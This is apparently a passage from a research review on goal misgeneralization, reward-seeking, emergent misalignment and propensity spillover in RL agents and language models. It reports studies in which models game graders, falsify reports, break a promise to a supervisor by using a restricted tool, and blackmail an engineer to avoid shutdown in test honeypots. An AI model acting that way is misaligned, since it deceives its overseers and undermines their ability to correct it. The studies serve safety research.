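Straight-line extrapolation makes this likely, since a slight change of slope near the data has a large effect far away. In a small ReLU network, Yue and colleagues found a distant point where the prediction moved about 4.5 times as much as it did at the point being corrected. At $\gamma=0.99$, raising the prediction by 1 would then raise the target by about 4.5, widening the gap between them by about 3.5. The preferred actions also tended to drift to the edge of the allowed range, where this effect is strong. Using steps 450 to 500 of one training run, the researchers predicted that the run would collapse at step 605, and it did.

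A physics surrogate trained on a solver's fixed answers doesn't have this feedback. *AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term with $\gamma$ is then missing, which explains why such collapses are much rarer in ordinary supervised training. The paper also derives a stability condition for Adam, the most common training algorithm in this field.

Layer normalisation helps because it weakens the influence of a correction on distant points. Yue and colleagues added it to the value networks of existing methods and trained them on 1% of the usual data. One method's total score on nine robot tasks rose from about 50 to 300, and another's from 70 to 228. It made little difference when they used all the data. Their theory leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that many methods use to calculate targets, and it doesn't cover agents that keep collecting data.

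Value functions can also be hard to fit even when the target is correct. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) studies a simple problem with states between 0 and 1 and two actions. Its value function varies more rapidly with a higher discount factor $\gamma$ or a longer horizon. After 400 passes through the data, an ordinary network still fitted this function poorly, even when trained on the true values, so feedback was not the cause. The network fitted it well after 2,000 passes, which shows that it was learning the high frequencies slowly.

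Yang and colleagues sped up learning by first passing the inputs through sine functions. But Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) found in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* that such networks were less robust than ReLU networks to noise in the agent's observations. As with PINNs, making high frequencies easier to learn doesn't by itself make a network generalize better.

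### The policy need not contain the reward model

A reward model affects a policy only through the scores it gives during training. Deleting the reward model afterward does not change the policy's behavior, and the scores it would have given in situations that never came up in training had no effect on the policy. The reward model's errors therefore should not be treated as a description of the trained policy's goals.

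*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes one way in which the two can come apart. It treats a language model as a mixture of simpler policies,

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),$$

and proposes that reinforcement learning may mostly change the weights $w_i$. Suppose one component answers everything confidently and another admits uncertainty. If the confident one earns more reward on the training questions, its weight rises, and the model also becomes more confident about medical questions that were not in training. This happens even if the reward model would have preferred caution there. The policy's behaviour in new situations depends on which components training strengthened, and the reward model's extrapolation doesn't come into it.

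Some systems keep using the fitted function after training. A best-of-$n$ system uses its reward model to choose every answer, and a Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. An extrapolation error in the fitted function can directly change what these systems do. For a policy that acts without a reward model, researchers have to study the policy's behaviour to find out what goal it has learned.

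## What goals do agents trained by reinforcement learning carry into new situations?

Researchers can test what goal a policy has learned by moving an object in a video game and seeing whether the agent follows it. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used this method in the first experiments designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. Later studies have examined which wrong goals agents learn and how to prevent this, and researchers have recently begun to look for a similar problem in language models.

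### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

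The training levels varied enough for the agents to learn to handle unfamiliar ones, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior in all of them. This is the same non-identifiability as in surrogates. The agents' inductive bias determined which goal they learned, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it much less often, and larger shares helped further. The coin also had some influence on agents that had only ever found it at the end of a level. They missed it less often than an agent would if it couldn't see the coin and only ran into it by accident.

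The agents could have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, a value function trained alongside the policy. On 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent kept going, so the policy had learned to move right, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall. A correct value function therefore might not be enough to give a policy the correct goal.

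Their formal test for goal misgeneralization worked on simple paths they constructed in a grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered until it hit a memorised route. In larger environments, the computation quickly becomes impractical.

### When two goals almost tie

An agent can finish training with a wrong goal even if that goal was an imperfect guide to reward during training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests but not for collecting the keys, one of which was used up by each chest. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. They expect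 agents to learn such substitute goals when these are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a game in which apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields destroy monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. The training data could have distinguished valuing apples from valuing shields, because apples had earned reward and shields never had. But overvaluing shields lost the agent little reward within 25 steps. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

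The 25-step agent didn't ignore apples completely. Its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when there are monsters", so a learned goal can be partly right.

In a third example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers paired it with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its past reward was one of its inputs, so it could observe that it was losing reward. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing agent that nobody had designed to fail.

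Goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model asked for each unknown before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Under their definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is still capable of the intended task, for instance after a little extra training.

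An agent may also pass through several wrong goals on the way to the right one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent looked for cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage. The estimated complexity of the policy rose in steps as its performance improved. This resembles how networks fit broad shapes before fine ones, although the simple solution here is a rule of action and has no obvious frequency. If training had stopped in the second stage, the agent would have kept the wrong goal despite seeing many episodes that contradicted it.

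### Training where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare counterexamples in training may not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward on only a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops at some small distance $\varepsilon$ from the best possible average reward. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can end with this agent. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible, not which agent the inductive bias will favour.

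Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst loss instead of the average. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is how far its expected reward $V$ falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. Ideally, this produces the policy that minimises the maximum regret, $\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible maximum is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to keep adding training profiles where its output differs most from the solver's.

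The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate. It also depends on the adversary finding the worst of those levels and on the reward being correct on them.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds with a mouse in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in one world and usually on a dish in another, and the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of the levels contradicted it, but 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish world. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these results suggest that the share of counterexamples an agent needs depends heavily on the task.

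The regret-based methods needed fewer. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all of them produced the right goal at 1%. The best method created new levels by editing existing ones and calculated the regret exactly. It succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. However, this calculation required solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is impossible for most real tasks.

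When the same method had to estimate regret from the agent's best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well on the levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done there. The methods also failed if no training level contradicted the wrong goal, unless the edits could create such a level.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

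If some goals remain tied, it would help to predict which one an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained 96 copies of those agents on a second goal. For each of 276 pairs of objects, all 108 agents chose between the two objects in 100 mazes. Some objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

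The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma(s_A-s_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the others. Nothing in training had required the choices between new objects to fit together like this.

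The agents generally relied more on shape than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite: their agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and in 89% of 102 runs it then chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both studies used convolutional networks, so these networks don't always favour the same feature. The studies used different objects and images, and the preference may have to be measured for each new setting.

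Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature less. A simplified model shows why the order of training mattered. In this model, an object's score is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the total reaches 4. An agent that trains on a black cross then values black at 2 and crosses at 2. When it moves on to a red cross, the score starts at 2, so training raises red only to 1 and crosses to 3. This agent prefers a black ring to a red ring, although its latest goal was red. If the order were reversed, it would prefer the red ring.

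Brown and Young's own method similarly represents an agent by a few hidden values and simulates how training would change them, without running the agent. It predicted the agents' choices accurately, even for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

These results differ from Göring and colleagues' retraining experiments, in which data from one valley ruined what a network had learned about the other. Later training evidently erases earlier behaviour in only some cases. Brown and Young could also describe every object by its colour and shape, but nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model's goals.

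### Do language models pursue their grader's approval?

Reinforcement learning for language models uses a grader, such as a reward model or a program that checks answers. Training may therefore also fail to distinguish the goal of doing what the developers intended from the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

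*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

A model can seek reward without reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but doesn't, because it expects a grader to notice. The model behaves as intended, but for a reason that may not apply when nobody is grading.

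A model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. It may also distrust claims in its prompt about the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages.

They made two copies of each model. The first learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second learned the reverse. If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

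$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of }f\text{ in the first copy}-\text{rate of }f\text{ in the second}.$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a general preference for list comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, giving a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. With a single copy, the researchers couldn't have ruled out that the documents had just made list comprehensions more familiar, or that the model predicted that users wanted them too.

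Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On three features of coding style, the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. The models had become more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authorities in general.

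The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports. Beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task made little difference to the early checkpoint's behaviour but strongly affected the late one's.

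To check the measure, the researchers used models whose tendencies they already knew. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models, one each to flatter users, graders and OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gap always favoured the authority the model had been trained to flatter. Because the gap was already clearly positive before any training to hack, the trend across checkpoints is better evidence than a single score.

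The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 differs in many ways, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

A trait can become more common in training without being the cause of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each output by a factor $w$, which averages 1. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's frequency then changes by

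$$\mathbb E[ws]-\mathbb E[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s).$$

If 10% of outputs involve reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely on average, the frequency rises to 15%. The rise is the same whether the reasoning earned the extra reward or merely accompanied something else that did. If no output has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. In a small simulated policy, the equation's predictions closely matched the trait's frequency.

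Task variety matters because an agent practises a narrow habit on only one kind of task. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from March 2026, treats a language model as acting on one of several competing motivations. In the mechanism that Puria (2026) summarises in *Puria's Shortform*, reward improves a behaviour and strengthens the motivation behind it, and both effects spread to similar tasks.

A simplified version of such a model shows the consequence. Suppose training covers $K$ kinds of task equally often. On each kind, a narrow habit produces a small share $q$ of the answers, while reward-seeking produces a small share $p$ on every kind. Both earn $\Delta$ more reward than the average answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a motivation strengthens in proportion to how often the model acts on it, so while the shares are small,

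$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}\approx\Delta\,p^2,\qquad \frac{dq}{d\tau}\approx\frac{\Delta}{K}\,q^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the amount of training. Both shares grow slowly at first and then rise sharply, near $\tau=1/(\Delta p_0)$ for reward-seeking and $\tau=K/(\Delta q_0)$ for the narrow habits, where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the starting shares. Reward-seeking takes off first if

$$K>\frac{q_0}{p_0}.$$

If each narrow habit starts at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.01%, reward-seeking becomes common first only when there are more than 100 kinds of task. With a fixed amount of training, adding more kinds of task delays every narrow habit but not reward-seeking. If training stops early enough, neither becomes common.

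Halving $p_0$ doubles the number of kinds of task needed, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* also finds a nearly straight boundary between runs that reward-seeking dominates and runs that it doesn't. The simplified calculation assumes that practice on one kind of task strengthens reward-seeking just as much on all the others. If this strengthening carries over only partly, reward-seeking has less of an advantage.

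Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written by researchers from four organisations, describes a more general mathematical framework for which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address the root cause.

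### What variety cannot rule out

Moving the coin makes "go right" an unsuccessful strategy, because an agent that follows it loses reward. But adding training situations with the same grader doesn't penalize "get the reward", because a sufficiently skilled reward-seeker earns the highest available score in all of them.

Varied training can also favour the intended goal. "Do what the user wants" is as broad as "get the reward", and it may start out much more common in a model that is already helpful. If so, the calculation above favours the intended goal as long as both goals earn the same reward. But when a grader mistakenly accepts a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, a reward-seeker can earn more than a model that does what the user asked. The effect of varied training on goals therefore depends partly on how often the grader is wrong and on whether the model can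 exploit its mistakes.

Minimax regret could make this worse if a flawed grader supplies the reward. An honest model would then have high measured regret wherever cheating would score better. An adversary searching for high regret would find those situations, and training on them would teach the model to cheat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations but leave the problem to future work.

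Even evidence of reward-seeking wouldn't fully identify a model's goal. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as wanting reward on the current task. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to prevent developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these two motivations. A model with either one would try to please the grader during training, but the two kinds of model could behave very differently once they believed grading had ended for good.

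## How predictably do trained propensities spread in language models?

Seeking a grader's approval is one of many propensities that a language model can pick up in training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset, to change one propensity or make it better at one kind of task. This often changes other propensities too, a side effect researchers call spillover. Some spillover follows patterns, but they aren't clear enough for developers to skip testing.

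### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered the best-known example by accident. They fine-tuned language models to complete programs with code that had security holes. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Even training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can produce it. In each case the training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code when completing programs", and a broad one, such as "harm the user". As with surrogates, the data don't determine which rule the model follows elsewhere.

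### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that researchers can predict where it will appear. They studied 12 combinations of six models and four harmful datasets. Each fine-tuned model answered 822 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations, that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another language model rated how evil each answer was, from 0 to 100.

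The predictor uses only the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of internal values in one of its middle layers after it has read prompt $x$, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average of these lists over the training prompts. The distance from $x$ to the training data is

$$d(x)=1-\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\bar\phi}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\bar\phi\|}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average evilness score. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations, meaning that the fine-tuned models generally behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

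Dong and Cheng could predict a simple surrogate's error from the unfamiliar frequencies in its input. For language models, researchers can use the distance between internal values as a comparable measure.

The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts, and single prompts are much harder to predict. If the correlation for single prompts is $r$, and the rest of the variation is independent noise, then averaging over groups of $m$ prompts gives a correlation of about

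$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/m}}.$$

With $m=20$, a correlation of −0.23 for single prompts is enough to produce a correlation of −0.73 for the groups. Li and colleagues also report the best-performing layer for each model, although many others showed the same trend. The rating model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings.

The apparent effect of distance may also partly reflect how open-ended the prompts were. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, people ask for advice, and open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to those datasets. Open-ended prompts leave more room for harmful answers, so they might have drawn worse answers at any distance. This can't explain the results for insecure code, where closer prompts were not clearly more open-ended.

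### The same content in another format

To test whether the form of the data matters, Li and colleagues rewrote some of the datasets without changing their content. In one, the user originally asked what kind of music the model liked, and the model praised recorder solos. In the new version, the user asked for a Python function that returned the model's favourite kind of music, and the model wrote one that returned the same sentence. They also turned the insecure code into answers to requests for programming advice.

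Changing the format shifted the rate of misaligned answers by about half. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions, which look more like the test questions. Similarly, FourCastNet forecast the strongest cyclones well only when its training data included strong cyclones from at least one ocean.

Format also affected what the models learned internally. Earlier work reported that emergently misaligned models share a "misalignment direction", a pattern in their internal numerical values that researchers can remove to make the models behave better. Li and colleagues found similar directions in two copies of the model Olmo, one trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

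Removing the medical copy's direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the same direction from the insecure-code copy raised that copy's rate to 15.3%. A safeguard built on one dataset could therefore increase misbehavior in a model whose misbehavior comes from a different dataset.

### Small changes to a prompt

Distance poorly predicts how a model's answers will differ between prompts that mean nearly the same thing. Li and colleagues took eight standard test questions and added a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each. The spread in evilness scores across versions of the same question averaged between 52 and 74 points, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted which versions would get the worst answers (correlations between −0.06 and −0.12), and it did little better with paraphrases.

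A more detailed predictor worked better. Li and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ along which the original model's internal values best predicted the fine-tuned model's evilness scores $y_i$:

$$v=\arg\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl((\phi_i-\bar\phi)\cdot w-y_i\bigr)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the internal values for prompt $i$, averaged over the response, $\bar\phi$ is now the matching average for the training data, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large weights. The correlations with evilness ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and from 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But fitting $v$ requires scores from the fine-tuned model on hundreds of prompts, so developers can't find this direction before fine-tuning, as they can with the distance.

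### A change of character?

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment differently. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large collection of text. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, training a model to write insecure code may also make it malicious in other ways, because malicious characters are more likely to write such code.

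Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, describe the selection as a shift in probabilities. In its simplest form, it follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid D)\propto P(c)\,P(D\mid c),$$

where $c$ is a character and $D$ is the new training data. Suppose a helpful character is initially 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one, but the malicious one is twice as likely to write each insecure program. After ten programs the odds have shifted by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and the two characters are about equally probable. A careless but well-meaning programmer would also write insecure code, however, so the examples alone don't show which character the model will adopt.

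The persona account explains why the misbehaviour is so broad, which distance alone does not. It also fits *The Assistant Axis*, which found that post-training only loosely ties models to their usual persona. Restricting a model's activations to a fixed range along one direction stabilised its behaviour, even when users tried to push it into another role.

Li and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona. They gave four original models such a persona without training, either by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. If the account were right, these models should misbehave on the same prompts as the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil the further a prompt was from the insecure-code data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average correlation was −0.08 for the models given the instruction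 and +0.43 for those given the examples.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the instruction, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Google's Gemma. So the test is good evidence against a uniform switch to one evil persona, but weaker evidence against personas in general. A fine-tuned model might adopt a malicious character mainly in contexts that resemble its training data. Hunter and colleagues describe a result of this kind from Betley's team, in which models that had learned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

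### Which propensities move together

Hunter and colleagues looked at a wider range of propensities. They studied 24, including power-seeking, cooperation, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened each one in turn with four methods:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
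- reinforcement learning, with a rating of the propensity as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the pretrained version of the same model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method was used on every model.

After each run, a language model rated the answers for all 24 propensities from 0 to 100. If $p_B$ is the rating for propensity $B$ as a fraction of 100, the spillover from $A$ to $B$ is essentially

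$$S(A\to B)=\frac{1}{\sigma_B}\left[\operatorname{mean}\Bigl(\log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\Bigr)_{\text{after}}-\operatorname{mean}\Bigl(\log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\Bigr)_{\text{before}}\right].$$

The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50 to 73 counts as much as one from 90 to 96. Dividing by $\sigma_B$, the standard deviation across answers, makes different propensities comparable. The typical spillover was about a quarter of the change in the propensity that Hunter and colleagues were trying to strengthen.

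They then tried to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning in several ways:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average shift in the propensity when the others were trained | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
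| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| How the traits correlate in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts of its own changes | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The best prediction method was to run the same experiment on other models. Part of its success may come from the shared training examples, because an answer written to show cooperation also has a certain tone, length and level of confidence, and every model learns from those features too. Two of the three models are also closely related. A developer could still test a fine-tuning dataset on a small model before using it on a large one.

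Using system prompts to predict spillover takes little compute, but it did no better than a predictor that ignores which propensity the training targets. Hunter and colleagues call this predictor drift. It forecasts the change in power-seeking, for example, from the average change in power-seeking across all the other fine-tuning runs. Much of the spillover therefore seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning.

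Claude Opus 5.5 had a harder task, because it could read the test questions and the definitions of the propensities but none of the results. Telling it to reason from a particular theory made little difference. Its best forecasts got the direction of the change right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the models' predictions about themselves.

Human psychology partly predicted how trained traits spread. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, although cooperative people tend to be more considerate. Training a model to claim sentience raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. A developer who trained for either trait and tested only that trait would have missed these changes.

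A statistical analysis of 19 of the propensities found three groups that explain about half the variation and appear in all three models. In one group, for instance, narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence rise together. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is broadly right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why different training methods produce different spillover. They ran each combination only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to chance.

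Evidence from a much smaller model suggests that fine-tuning can affect a model's abilities as well as its propensities. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to reproduce the range of answers people give to surveys. How well this carried over to new topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

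### Where a change appears and what else changes

The correlation of −0.73 might seem to conflict with the much weaker forecasts of spillover, but the two studies predict different things. Let $\Delta_{A\to B}(x)$ be the change in propensity $B$ on prompt $x$ after training for propensity $A$. Li and colleagues keep $A$ and $B$ fixed. They already know that the model has become more harmful, and they predict which prompts $x$ will show it. Hunter and colleagues average over the prompts,

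$$S(A\to B)\approx\operatorname{mean}_x\,\Delta_{A\to B}(x),$$

and predict which pairs of propensities will have a large average.

Being able to predict which prompts will show the strongest effects of training doesn't help much with predicting which other propensities will change. A developer who knows that the effects of cooperation training are strongest on prompts about teamwork still doesn't know whether the model will also become more willing to help with a crime. The sizes of the two correlations aren't comparable either, since one comes from groups of prompts and the other from pairs of propensities.

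### Training on advice and training on the test

Developers also need to know whether good behaviour spreads. Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this failure to compare ways of training older Claude models. The main measure was how often the models misbehaved in three "honeypots", test scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

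The most direct approach was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

Yet this success didn't carry over to a separate automated audit, which tested the models in a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. When a model has trained on cases like those in a test, a good score on that test is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

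Kutasov and colleagues did better with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the model itself has to act. The advice dataset matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model had the best overall misbehaviour score in the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct actions. The quality of the answers mattered. Claude had rewritten each one to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The answers in the honeypot dataset had not been rewritten in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the change of situation and how much from better answers.

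It also doesn't contradict the results on distance, even though the synthetic scenarios looked more like the honeypots than the advice did. Two situations that look different may produce similar activations in the model if both involve a conflict between a goal and a rule, though Kutasov and colleagues did not measure this.

Other recent work also finds that good behaviour can spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and the improvements persisted when users tried to undermine them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten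 problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models, in long audit conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not used.

By contrast, Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes don't rule this out, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. A developer can refine a method against those benchmarks until it works, but gets no such feedback on problems that nobody has yet identified.

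### Does behaviour fall back to the earlier model?

Some surrogates and classifiers return to a constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. The natural counterpart for a fine-tuned language model would be to return to its behaviour before fine-tuning. This is an inference from separate experiments, because none of these studies was designed to test the comparison with physics.

A simplified calculation shows why it might happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where fine-tuning changes only the weights $w$. A training step that raises this tendency on $N$ training prompts adds $\eta\sum_i\phi(x_i)$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. On any other prompt, the tendency then changes by

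$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)=\eta N\,\bar\phi\cdot\phi(x).$$

If the lists $\phi(x)$ all have about the same length, this change is proportional to $1-d(x)$, so it is largest for prompts close to the training data and disappears at a distance of 1. Real fine-tuning also changes the internal values, so the calculation makes the inference plausible but doesn't establish it.

Li and colleagues' results fit this picture, since their fine-tuned models became less harmful as prompts got further from the training data. But the original models were presumably harmless on most of these prompts, so the low scores far from the training data could mean either that the models returned to their original behavior or that they gave bland answers to anything unfamiliar.

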